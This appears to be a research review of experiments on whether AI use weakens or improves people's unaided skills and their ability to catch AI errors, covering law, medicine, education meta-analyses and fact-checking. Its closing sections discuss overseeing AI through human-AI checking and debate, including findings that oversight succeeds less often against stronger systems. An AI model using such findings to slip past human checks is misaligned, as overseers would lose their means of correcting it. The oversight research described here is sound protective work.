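In autumn 2025, four law professors at the University of Minnesota (Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz) ran an experiment in which about 100 second- and third-year law students did the work of a junior lawyer. Students who used AI to learn a legal rule were better at applying it alone than those who had not, though the professors had expected them to be worse.

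Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, sets out the four tasks:

1. **Summarizing the law.** Students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo on when restrictions attached to an object bind its later owners. A random half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. **Answering questions.** They answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
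3. **Applying the law.** They had up to an hour to advise a client with a new set of facts, again without AI.
4. **Revising.** Everyone had 20 minutes to improve the second memo with AI.

Students with AI wrote summaries that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and they also wrote better advice in the third task. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says the AI group's advantage in the third task disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of each student's summary. He thinks it is very clear that AI helped students understand the rule and that this understanding carried over.

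The students could look at their own summaries during the third task, so a simpler possibility is that those who had used AI did better because they still had the better notes it had helped them write. Adjusting for summary quality would remove the advantage in either case, because a good summary could reflect a better understanding or just be a better document to work from.

The closed-book questions separate better understanding from better notes more cleanly, because nobody had any notes. On those questions, the paper reports only that earlier AI use did not diminish comprehension. That is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence that AI improved students' understanding. Researchers could settle the question by taking away everyone's notes before the third task, or by giving some students without AI a good summary written by someone else.

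Time pressure may also have held back the control group. A commenter on the Leiter Reports blog post *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) argued that 75 minutes was too short to absorb the sources and write a memo. Schwarcz replied that the sources came to under 5,000 words, that the researchers had tested the time limit beforehand and that the control group took 69 minutes on average. He acknowledged that the researchers could not tell how long students had spent reading. But a 69-minute average is so close to the limit that many students could still have been working when time ran out.

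If the control group was rushed, the experiment would still be relevant to law firms, where deadlines are common, but less relevant to a student with a whole evening to study. Schwarcz and his colleagues had expected the control group to do better, so they had no reason to set an unfair time limit.

How students used the AI probably mattered as well. Their instructions were to have Gemini draft the rule, then read the sources, check its answer and ask about anything unclear. Without these instructions, they might have skipped the reading.

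In the revision task, weak memos tended to improve and strong ones to get worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students accepted changes that made precise writing vaguer, and Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports his advice to limit AI use under tight deadlines. The advice is sensible, but the result gives it little support because regression to the mean could also produce this pattern. A student with a very high mark has usually written a good memo and also had some luck with the topic or the grader. That luck is unlikely to repeat, so the next mark tends to be lower even if the work is just as good. The reverse is true of very low marks. Measuring this effect would have required a group that revised without AI.

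Schwarcz told Law360 that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer". The experiment lasted three hours and tested one area of law that students had just studied, so it can't support that claim. He was more cautious on the podcast, where he said he still worries about how frequent AI use affects students' ability to learn the law. He said he mainly tries to teach that ability, since students will forget most of the rules.

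### Remembering the answer to a business problem

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) also found better unaided answers after AI use, this time among adults with less education. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, they recruited 1,174 people in Argentina aged 25 to 45, most of them employed. Of these, 520 had at most a high school diploma and had completed less than half of any further qualification. The other 654 had completed more than half of a further qualification, and most had finished it.

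Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a café. They had to study a short report, work out the cause and propose a solution. Half of them, chosen at random, had a GPT-4.1 assistant that already had the report. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered three questions without AI. They had to state the root cause of the problem, as if the boss had not yet read their reply, and answer two multiple-choice questions about the report.

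| Effect of access to AI | Less education | More education |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the boss, with AI | +1.24 SD | +0.83 SD |
| Questions afterwards, without AI | +0.17 SD | +0.07 SD |

Without AI, the replies of people with more education were 0.55 SD better than those of people with less education. AI access reduced this gap to 0.14 SD. On the unaided questions, only the gain for people with less education was statistically significant, but the two groups' gains did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), so the experiment does not show that less educated people retained more.

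Cruces and colleagues suggest that the carry-over came from genuine engagement with the problem. The questions cannot really show this, because they were about the same problem. AI made people much more likely to find the root cause, and the first question required them to name it. Someone who just remembered the AI's answer would score well on it. The whole gain came from this question, and access to AI had no effect on the multiple-choice questions.

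Among those who used the assistant, 64% pasted its complete text into their reply. This did not lower average scores afterwards, which suggests that many people at least read what they pasted. The researchers would have needed a new problem about a different business to test whether participants had become better at diagnosing business problems.

The experiment is otherwise strong. The unaided answers counted towards participants' pay, and attrition was nearly equal, with 64% of the AI group and 66% of the controls completing the study. About 13% of the controls seem to have used AI against the rules, while 16% of the AI group never used the assistant, so the groups' rates of use differed by about 70 percentage points. Dividing the effect of being assigned to the AI group by this difference suggests that using AI raised the less educated group's unaided score by about 0.24 SD.

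The less educated participants gained the most from AI while they had it, as the junior patent lawyers did. Unlike the juniors, they kept some of the gain after losing access to it, but remembering an AI's diagnosis for a few minutes is much easier than correcting an unfamiliar patent.

### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling is the colonoscopy study that Trattner discusses. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before an AI system was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The system analyzed the video during the examination and flagged possible adenomas. According to Scientific American, the doctors worked in Poland, had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies and had the system only on some days.

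This fall of about a fifth is a serious loss if the doctors really did get worse, but without a randomized comparison group, it could have other causes. One possibility is a change in the mix of patients, because adenomas are more common in older people. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors find them in 35% of their older patients and 15% of their younger ones. If 67% of patients are older, the overall rate is 0.67 × 35 + 0.33 × 15, or 28.4%. If only 37% are older, the rate is 22.4%, even though the doctors are as skilled as before. Such a change could happen if clinics tended to save the AI for patients at higher risk.

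In this example, the share of older patients would have to fall by almost half to explain the whole drop, and a change that large would be easy to see in hospital records. A smaller change in patients could still explain part of the drop, as could busier clinics or different equipment. Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, such as age, but they need random assignment to deal with the rest.

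To measure deskilling, researchers would have to give the AI to a random half of the doctors for several months, switch it off for everyone and then compare how well the two groups perform. If they instead gave it to every doctor and chose at random which days it was switched on, they would measure only how much worse the doctors perform when it is off.

Researchers should also keep the AI off for a while. Doctors who are used to alerts may watch the screen less carefully when the alerts first disappear, then readjust within days. A drop in detection that lasted for weeks would be better evidence that they had lost some of their ability to recognize adenomas.

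The Polish doctors and the senior patent lawyers both had years of experience and about three months with AI, but the results suggest that AI weakened the doctors' skills and strengthened the lawyers'. The weakness of the Polish comparison may fully explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the groups practised different skills. The colonoscopy system took over noticing adenomas, the skill the researchers later measured. InFlow took over some of the writing, but the lawyers still had to judge its suggestions, which is good practice for correcting a draft. If so, AI can weaken one professional skill while strengthening another, and the result depends on which skill the researchers test.

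### Customer support when the AI stops working

*Generative AI at Work*, a 2025 study of customer support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, used software outages as unplanned tests of work without AI. An AI assistant suggested replies while agents chatted with customers of a large software company. Cruces and colleagues report that the study covered 5,172 agents and that those with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* reports a gain of 34% for new and less skilled agents and minimal effects for the most experienced.

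These gains may have come from agents sending the AI's replies without learning anything. But the assistant sometimes failed, and agents then had to answer customers without suggestions. If they had learned from the suggestions, and not only copied them, they should still have been faster at those times than before they had the AI.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that agents stayed faster during outages, especially those who had used the assistant for longer. This fits the idea that the agents learned from repeatedly seeing good replies, much as people in the cover-letter experiments learned from reading a better letter. It is also encouraging for beginners, who showed no average gain in the patent experiment.

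Outages have some advantages over a planned test, because agents do not choose when they happen or prepare for them, and the work is their normal job. But support agents get faster with experience even without AI, so the researchers have to compare them with agents who have not yet received it. This comparison is less reliable than a randomized one, because the company introduced the assistant in stages and mostly did not randomize who got it first. An outage may also coincide with other technical faults, which could bring in more customers or different problems.

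Speed is also only part of the job. An agent who has memorized good replies to common questions will be quick during an outage but may be no better at problems the AI never helped with. A company could test this by switching the assistant off at random times and grading how agents handle unusual problems.

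## Combining results that disagree

Results so far for work done without AI range from a loss of about 0.7 SD among programmers learning Trio to gains of about 0.4 SD among people practising cover letters. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, which depends heavily on which studies the researchers include and what those studies tested.

Contractor and Reyes calculated one of the most useful averages for judging learning, using 14 randomized trials (not including their own) in which students took a test without AI. Students who had been given access to AI scored 0.19 SD higher on average than those who had not (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29).

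### Which trials went into the average

A trial had to meet seven rules:

1. The researchers assigned AI at random.
2. They reported the effect in SDs, or gave enough figures to convert it.
3. They reported a standard error or confidence interval, or enough to work one out.
4. Students took the learning test without AI.
5. The comparison group had no AI and no special substitute, such as human tutoring or structured hints.
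6. At least 50 people took part.
7. They were students, not working professionals or general online participants.

These rules suit a school or university deciding whether to allow AI, but they leave out many of the best-known results:

| Result outside the average | Effect on unaided scores | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers learning Trio (Shen and Tamkin) | −0.74 SD | Working professionals |
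| Second fractions experiment (Liu and colleagues) | −0.19 SD | Online participants |
| Chatbot compared with note-taking (Kreijkes and colleagues) | −0.44 SD on facts | Comparison group had a substitute |
| Monthly exams in China (Strömberg and colleagues) | −20% | Not randomized |
| Cover letters (Lira and colleagues) | +0.38 SD | Online participants |
| Correcting patent drafts (Autor and colleagues) | +0.32 SD | Working professionals |

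The rules exclude gains as well as losses, so they don't look designed to favour AI. But the average of 0.19 SD covers only students, so it is not evidence about programmers or lawyers.

The pooled analysis includes the Turkish mathematics experiment, but the experiment's main finding nearly disappears there. Contractor and Reyes first averaged the estimates within each study, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The estimated loss of 0.19 SD with the ordinary chatbot was less precise than the estimated loss of 0.01 SD with the tutor, so the experiment enters the pool as a loss of about 0.06 SD. For a school that plans to offer an ordinary chatbot, the 0.19 SD estimate is more relevant.

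### How random-effects averaging works

Suppose three trials estimate effects of −0.2, 0 and 0.6 SD, each with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.1 SD.

The simplest method, a common-effect average, assumes that AI has the same true effect in all three trials. The average is 0.4 ÷ 3, or 0.13 SD. Its standard error is 0.1 ÷ √3, or 0.06, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.25. The result looks like a small but fairly definite benefit.

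The assumption is clearly wrong here. If the true effects were equal, two of these trials would rarely differ by more than 0.3 SD, yet the highest and lowest results are 0.8 SD apart. A random-effects average allows the true effect to vary between trials and estimates by how much:

1. **Measure the spread of the results.** They lie −0.33, −0.13 and 0.47 from their mean. The squares of these distances add up to about 0.35, and dividing by 2 (one less than the number of trials) gives a variance of 0.17.
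2. **Subtract the part due to chance.** Chance alone would produce a variance of 0.1², or 0.01. This leaves about 0.16 for real differences between the trials.
3. **Recalculate the uncertainty.** The standard error of the average is now √(0.17 ÷ 3), or 0.24.

The average is still 0.13 SD, but the interval now runs from −0.34 to 0.60, so these three trials differ too much to show whether AI helps on average.

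When trials differ in size, the method also changes how much each one counts. In a common-effect average, a trial with a standard error of 0.05 gets 16 times the weight of a trial with a standard error of 0.2. In a random-effects average, it gets only about 1.2 times the weight if the true effects have a variance of 0.16 across trials. Weighting trials almost equally makes sense if each one samples a different situation, but it also gives small, badly run trials a lot of influence. Contractor and Reyes used a random-effects average, so this applies to their pooled estimate too.

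### Why the average does not predict the next classroom

The interval from −0.34 to 0.60 describes the average effect across many settings. A teacher wants to know the effect in one classroom, which could be far from the average. In the invented example, the true effects have an SD of √0.16, or 0.4. Combining this spread with the uncertainty about the average gives a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting should usually fall. It runs from about −0.8 to +1.05 SD, which is still too narrow because three trials give only a crude estimate of the spread.

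More trials would make the estimate of the average effect more precise, but they wouldn't reduce the differences between classrooms. A thousand trials might put the average at 0.13 SD, give or take a few hundredths, and the next classroom could still easily see a large loss or a large gain.

The 14 real trials vary less than the invented ones. Estimated roughly from the published effects and sample sizes, the true effects have an SD of about 0.17, and the prediction interval for a new trial runs from about −0.2 to +0.6 SD. The average benefit is fairly clear, but a new trial could find a modest loss without contradicting it.

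A teacher usually knows something about the classroom where the AI will be used that the average result doesn't reflect. If the three invented trials tested a homework chatbot, a tutor that gave hints, and a set of planned lessons, a teacher choosing a homework chatbot should give the most weight to the first trial.

### Meta-analyses that mix two kinds of test

Most published meta-analyses report larger benefits than Contractor and Reyes do. *ChatGPT's impact on student learning outcomes* (Xinning Wu et al., 2026) combined 35 studies with 4,193 participants and found an average gain of 0.67 SD. *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement* (Doo and Park, 2026) reviewed 22 publications and found a moderate gain. UMPI's *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* summarizes a review of 69 experiments that also found better academic performance.

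One likely reason for the larger effects is that many studies let students use AI on the final test, so the reported learning gains partly reflect help from AI during the test. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) includes ten studies of people learning to program, with 1,069 participants in total. In three of the studies, the AI group could also use AI in the exam.

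| Exam | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI group could use AI | +0.76 SD | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| No AI | −0.06 SD | −0.36 to 0.24 |
| All studies together | +0.14 SD | −0.18 to 0.47 |

The overall average of 0.14 SD is a poor estimate of both assisted performance and learning. Whether students could use AI in the exam accounted for about 45% of the variation between studies. None of the other features tested, such as study length or students' level of education, explained any of the variation.

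This comparison has weaknesses. Only three studies allowed AI in the exam, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Six of the ten studies were not properly randomized. The result for exams without AI is so imprecise that the true effect could be a larger loss than the one in Turkey, or a gain as large as the average that Contractor and Reyes found.

The commentary *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* also argues that the choice of outcome measures severely limits what anyone can conclude from meta-analyses in the wider literature on AI in education, and that some of them overstate the evidence.

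The most prominent meta-analysis had more basic problems. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan combined 51 studies in 2025 and reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 SD. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* lists many errors in how they extracted data from the original studies. Another reanalysis, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, found no remaining evidence of a benefit.

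The journal retracted the paper in 2026 (404 Media, *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*). According to the *Retraction Note*, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic first raised the concerns, and Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal's messages about the retraction. By then, people had viewed the paper about 400,000 times, according to Riley's *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (2026).

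### Missing studies, small samples and old models

Publication bias arises when studies with impressive results are more likely to be published than studies that find no effect. It exaggerates effects most when studies are small. With 35 students in each group, for example, a difference has to reach about 0.47 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.1 SD and journals published only significant gains, every published gain would be at least 0.47 SD, so their average would still exaggerate the effect.

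In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues tested 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses for publication bias and found that it was severe. Correcting for it cut the average effect by about two-thirds, to 0.196 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.323. The prediction interval ran from −1.5 to +1.9 SD, which covers almost any result a classroom could produce. Some of that spread must come from bad measurement, since few teaching methods change scores by 1.5 SD.

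The corrected average almost equals Contractor and Reyes's 0.19 SD, but this is probably a coincidence. Bartoš and colleagues covered a much wider mix of AI tools and tests, so the two averages estimate different things.

In smaller collections of studies, Xinning Wu and colleagues detected no significant publication bias, and neither did *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics that is updated as new studies appear. Tests for publication bias often miss it when there are only a few dozen studies, so these results are only mildly reassuring. *LLAMA LIMA* puts the average gain at 0.50 SD, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.72. Regular updates do help with errors other than publication bias, and the *LLAMA LIMA* team removed one study after learning that it had reported data from another group's paper.

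Contractor and Reyes did not correct their average for publication bias, and gains were larger in the smaller trials they pooled. The simple average gain is about 0.12 SD for the six trials with more than 300 students and about 0.31 SD for the other eight. Publication bias could produce this pattern, but so could differences in subject. Three of the biggest gains in the smaller trials came from medical and dental students, who may have used AI in more useful ways. Leaving out all four medical and dental trials would lower the overall average to roughly 0.14 SD.

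Meta-analyses also lag behind the technology. Those by Xinning Wu and colleagues and by Doo and Park, along with the review of 69 experiments, include no studies from after 2024. Contractor and Reyes's pool is more recent, but it includes trials of Codex and GPT-3.5, which are far weaker than current models. Better models could help or harm learning more, so it is unclear whether to adjust older averages up or down. Maier and colleagues found that the average effect on programmers' productivity barely changed as they added studies up to 2025, even though the models had improved a lot. It is unknown whether the same is true of learning.

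### Stanford's review of AI in schools

Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues at Stanford (2026) did not calculate an average in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*. They searched a collection of 818 papers relevant to schools and found 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the 14 studies in which students themselves used AI took place in American schools, and much of the research measured only short-term results.

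Critics often quote "20 out of 800" as a sign of poor research, including Riley, who calls the field "a mess". The ratio is somewhat unfair, because most of the 818 papers described how people use AI or tested software, and were not meant to measure an effect on learning. Only about 100 were randomized trials or close substitutes. If 20 of those were good, roughly four in five still fell short.

Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated the review in November 2026. Of 868 newly added papers, 201 were randomized trials or close substitutes, and 32 met the standard, bringing the total that met it to 52. In five of the new studies, students in American schools used AI themselves. An AI model did the first round of screening and may have rejected some good studies, though at least two researchers checked each study that the review discusses.

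The update weakened one of the earlier conclusions. In March, the researchers thought AI tools with teaching restrictions showed more promise than general chatbots. By November, they had found a trial in which students who immediately received answers with explanations learned more than those who received hints first. They now think the content of the help may matter more than the type of tool. They still favour using AI to understand material over using it to produce work, but neither use had consistent effects. They found no good evidence on whether any gains last long term.

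Some of the 52 studies that meet the standard provide little evidence about learning. The brain-activity study by Kosmyna and colleagues had no test of unaided writing skill that could show harm. Other trials had only 20, 22 or 24 participants. With 12 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.8 SD in either direction.

The two searches also found mostly different trials. Only four of the 14 trials in Contractor and Reyes's average are among Stanford's 52 studies. This is partly because Stanford relied mainly on one preprint server and on work relevant to schools. But Stanford's list also includes trials that are missing from Contractor and Reyes's average even though they appear to meet all seven of their rules. In one, 85 Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation, and those with ChatGPT did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. In another, 179 American undergraduates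 studied AI for three days, and those with ChatGPT learned more. Because the missing trials found both harm and benefit, including them might not change the average much, but it would probably widen the spread of results.

### A checklist for a new study

Someone reading about a new study can learn most of what matters by asking seven questions. The table applies them to a claim in Riley's article in the magazine *Education Next*. Riley writes that Chinese students outsourced their homework to AI, that this "caused significant learning loss", and that "overall student performance" fell by 24% on the high school entrance exam. Riley bases the claim on Strömberg and colleagues' study of about 27,000 students.

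| Question | Answer for this claim |
|---|---|
| Who decided which people used AI? | The students did. The researchers compared changes over time, which helps, but "caused" is too strong. |
| What was the comparison? | Students who had not started using AI. The loss applies to AI users, not to students overall. |
| Could people use AI on the test? | No. The exams were closed-book, which is a major strength. |
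| When was the test? | Up to two years after students started, far later than in most experiments, though few students had used AI for that long. |
| How many people or classes were there, and who is missing? | With so many students, chance is a minor problem. Differences between users and non-users are a bigger one. |
| How large is the effect, and in what units? | Riley seems to have swapped two figures. Strömberg and colleagues report 18% for the high school exam and 24% for the college exam. Neither percentage converts to SDs without the average and spread of scores. |
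| What did people use, and how? | Ordinary chatbots, mostly for unsupervised homework. The result does not apply to a tutor that a teacher uses in class. |

Chinese students who started using AI went on to do worse on closed-book exams than students who had not, and a likely reason is that they had AI do their homework. This is worrying, but it is compatible with the average gain of 0.19 SD in the randomized trials, where researchers or teachers usually set aside time for students to learn.

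## Whether the lost skills are the ones needed to evaluate AI

A lower score on a mathematics exam or a programming quiz matters for the supervision of AI only if people use the missing skill to check AI's work. The worry that they do goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarizes it, the more an automated system does, the more its operators' skills decline, which leaves them least prepared when they most need to step in. Applied to AI assistants, the argument has five steps:

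1. **AI makes errors.** Researchers measure this directly, and the rate changes with every model and task.
2. **People have to catch some of them.** This is an assumption about how organizations will use AI. It fails wherever software can catch the errors that matter.
3. **Catching errors takes skill in the subject.** A few experiments have tested this by planting errors.
4. **That skill comes from practice.** Most of the experiments assume this. Older research on learning supports it, although people who read a finished cover letter learned more than people who practised writing one.
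5. **AI replaces the practice.** Experiments that compare practice with and without AI test whether this happens and lowers later scores. The answer has varied from task to task.

Most of those experiments ended with an exam or another task of the same kind, so they did not test whether people who practised with AI catch fewer of its errors. The experiment in which patent lawyers corrected a flawed AI draft came much closer to testing this, and the lawyers who had used AI did better.

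### Four parts of evaluation skill

Suppose an AI assistant tells a shop owner that raising a £100 price by 20% and then taking 20% off brings it back to £100. Checking this claim can involve four abilities:

- **Spotting the error:** noticing that the claim is wrong.
- **Explaining it:** seeing that the discount applies to the higher price, so the customer pays £96.
- **Knowing when to doubt:** deciding that this claim needs checking, while accepting other claims that are correct.
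- **Judging one's own competence:** recognizing whether one knows enough about percentages to decide, or should ask someone else.

| Ability | Tested on AI output with errors? | Tested after practice with and without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting an error | Yes, in several fields | Yes, when patent lawyers corrected a draft |
| Explaining it | Rarely | Partly, in the debugging questions about Trio |
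| Knowing when to doubt | Yes, mainly in medicine | Apparently not |
| Judging one's own competence | Mostly through surveys and interviews | Roughly, when Turkish students rated their own learning |

People miss many errors even when they have a reason to look for them. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) had a statistics chatbot make specific mistakes. The 177 learners had a textbook and a search engine, and could earn a small bonus by reporting problems. Learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

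Experts do better, but they don't always act on what they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 29% of the ratings that were wrong by two points and 55% of those wrong by four. Yet they revised their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct AI rating (17%) as after seeing a wrong one (21%).

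Few experiments have tested whether people can explain an error. The Trio quiz came closest, but people answering a debugging question usually know that the code contains an error, whereas someone reviewing AI-written code first has to find out whether it does.

A test of whether people know when to doubt AI has to measure how often they accept its correct answers as well as how often they reject its errors, because a person who rejects everything will never fall for an error. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions alone, then see an AI's answer with its sources and decide whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors switched 64% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time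 when they were right and the AI was wrong.

Doctors were much less likely to keep their own correct answer when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one. They kept it in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support the AI. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the sources, so the errors that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible.

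Trattner suggests measuring how well people judge their own competence by asking for the probability that each answer is correct and scoring it by the squared error. Someone who is 90% sure scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if right and 0.81 if wrong. Lower scores are better, so people who are likely to be wrong do better by admitting uncertainty. Surveys that ask students how much they learned are much cruder. The learners with the faulty statistics chatbot show why judging one's own competence matters. Some checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which is a poor rule for a beginner.

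### Does subject knowledge help people catch errors?

The clearest test of this used a calculator. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave undergraduates an on-screen calculator that added 15% to the answers to two problems. On one, it gave 1994 − 1942 as 60 instead of 52. Only 20 of the 94 students who used it on that problem corrected the answer or re-entered the calculation. On a harder division problem, 8 of 109 did.

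Students who knew more mathematics were more likely to become suspicious. Each additional correct answer on a 28-question test multiplied the odds by about 1.22. For a student with a 10% chance of noticing the error, five more correct answers would raise the chance to about 23%, so most such students would still miss it. In a later experiment, paying students for good performance made them more accurate overall but no more suspicious.

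Experience had a similar effect among radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
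|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost identically. A hospital with a reliable AI could therefore lose much of its ability to catch errors without any change in its everyday results. However, the experiment used far more wrong suggestions than a real system would make, and no patient's health depended on the ratings.

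General training about AI may not make up for missing expertise. Sánchez also reports a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour AI literacy course. Those who received suggestions with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial did not include doctors who hadn't taken the course, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

Subject experts also miss some errors. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) identified 49 kinds of error in an AI system that answers scholarly questions. Experts and the system's developer both named 20 of them, only the experts named 15, and only the developer named 14. Checking such a system well probably takes both subject expertise and knowledge of the system.

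None of these studies randomly varied how much participants knew about the subject. Numerate students may also be more careful, and experienced radiologists may be more confident about disagreeing with AI. A stronger test would teach a subject to a random half of the participants and then ask everyone to review AI output with planted errors.

### Repeated practice at checking claims

Trattner's framework sets out a four-group test of whether AI help with fact-checking leaves people better or worse at doing it themselves. One group sees the AI's verdict first, another sees the evidence and must judge the claim before seeing the verdict, a third checks claims without AI, and the fourth does something unrelated. A week or two later, everyone judges new claims without AI.

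Suppose people who practised with AI later judge claims without help as well as people who practised without it, but would score 20 points higher if they could use the AI. Trattner calls that extra accuracy "verification on loan", because people have it only while they have the tool.

A study that Trattner describes partly followed this design. It randomly assigned 552 American adults to see the AI's verdict first, see the evidence first or practise with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new health claims with evidence but no AI verdict. The evidence-first group's odds of judging a claim correctly were 0.79 times those of the verdict-first group (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). For example, if the verdict-first group got 70% right, the evidence-first group would get about 65%. Making people consider the evidence first therefore showed no benefit and may have done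 slight harm.

The framework also cites *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025). Over four weeks, 67 people attended three online sessions in which they judged whether news pictures and headlines were real or fake. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

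The chatbot raised accuracy about 21 percentage points while people had it. But accuracy at the start of the last session was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first (95% confidence interval from a 15.3-point loss to a 1.7-point gain), so people showed no sign of having learned to spot fakes. On new items that people judged right after using the chatbot, accuracy fell 15.3 points between the first and last sessions, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

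The 15-point fall is weak evidence that AI damaged a skill, because the study had no control group that did the sessions without AI. Later items may have been harder, or people may have got bored. Rani and colleagues suggest that dependence on the chatbot or tiredness within each session may explain part of the fall. Also, 38 of the 105 people recruited dropped out or failed attention checks.

Both studies are also limited as evidence about supervising AI, because participants practised judging claims but had little or no practice at catching the AI's mistakes. The assistant in Trattner's example always gave the correct verdict, and Rani and colleagues beforehand removed the items that their AI had misjudged. Trattner recommends that researchers who want to measure the ability to catch mistakes vary whether the AI is right.

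### Is unaided work the wrong test?

Most people will have AI at work, so a test without it may measure skills they no longer need. Trattner partly accepts this objection, noting that a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic.

The comparison with calculators is weaker for judgement. A calculator does the arithmetic, but its user still decides what to calculate. An AI assistant can also choose the method, interpret the result and write the recommendation, so the user has fewer chances to notice a mistake. Even with calculators, students who understood more mathematics were better at noticing a wrong answer.

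A better test would let both groups use AI at the end, along with the sources and software they would have at work. Some of the AI's output would be wrong, and researchers would count both the errors people caught and the correct work they rejected. An unaided exam is easier to run, and it is a useful substitute to the extent that its scores predict how people do on the realistic test. Researchers have rarely checked whether they do.

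### Using AI to check AI

AI can already find many errors that people would miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 of the errors, and all of them together found 93. The other seven were all information that Litvak had deleted from a paper. A reviewer who knows what a paper should contain might notice such a gap. Litvak did not count false alarms, so it is unclear how much work a person would still have to do to check the errors the AI reported.

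Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how to divide the checking between people and AI. Their Google DeepMind team had a fact-checking AI and human raters judge 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini. The AI was right about 87.7% of them and the average rater about 75.1%. The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers used the level of agreement as a measure of its confidence. They kept its verdict when it was confident and took a majority vote of people when it was not:

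| | Sentences | AI correct | Majority of people correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident | 1,638 | about 92.4% | not used |
| AI unsure | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

The combined accuracy is (1,638 × 92.4% + 280 × 71.3%) ÷ 1,918, or 89.3%. People who were less accurate than the AI overall still improved the result, because the researchers relied on them where the AI was weak.

On the sentences where the AI was unsure, raters who saw only its search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for raters without help. Also showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict helped them when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong.

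In a later round, after more practice, raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. The improvement did not come from a randomized comparison, and it may partly reflect weaker raters leaving. But it fits the idea that checking improves with practice, and it suggests that human skill still matters when AI help is available.

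Another way to use AI to check AI is debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates raised non-experts' accuracy on science and technology questions from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing a single AI argue for one answer did not help. The gain is encouraging, but each question had two options, so guessing would have given 50%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

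Other results are less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which AI assistance gave human judges no overall advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work in which four kinds of simulated oversight, including debate, all succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

People may also use AI to do the checking. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. Some said they had used another AI to confirm a criticism of a paper's code, or had not gone through the code themselves. In such cases, the expert's approval adds little independent evidence.

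### What a proof checker leaves to people

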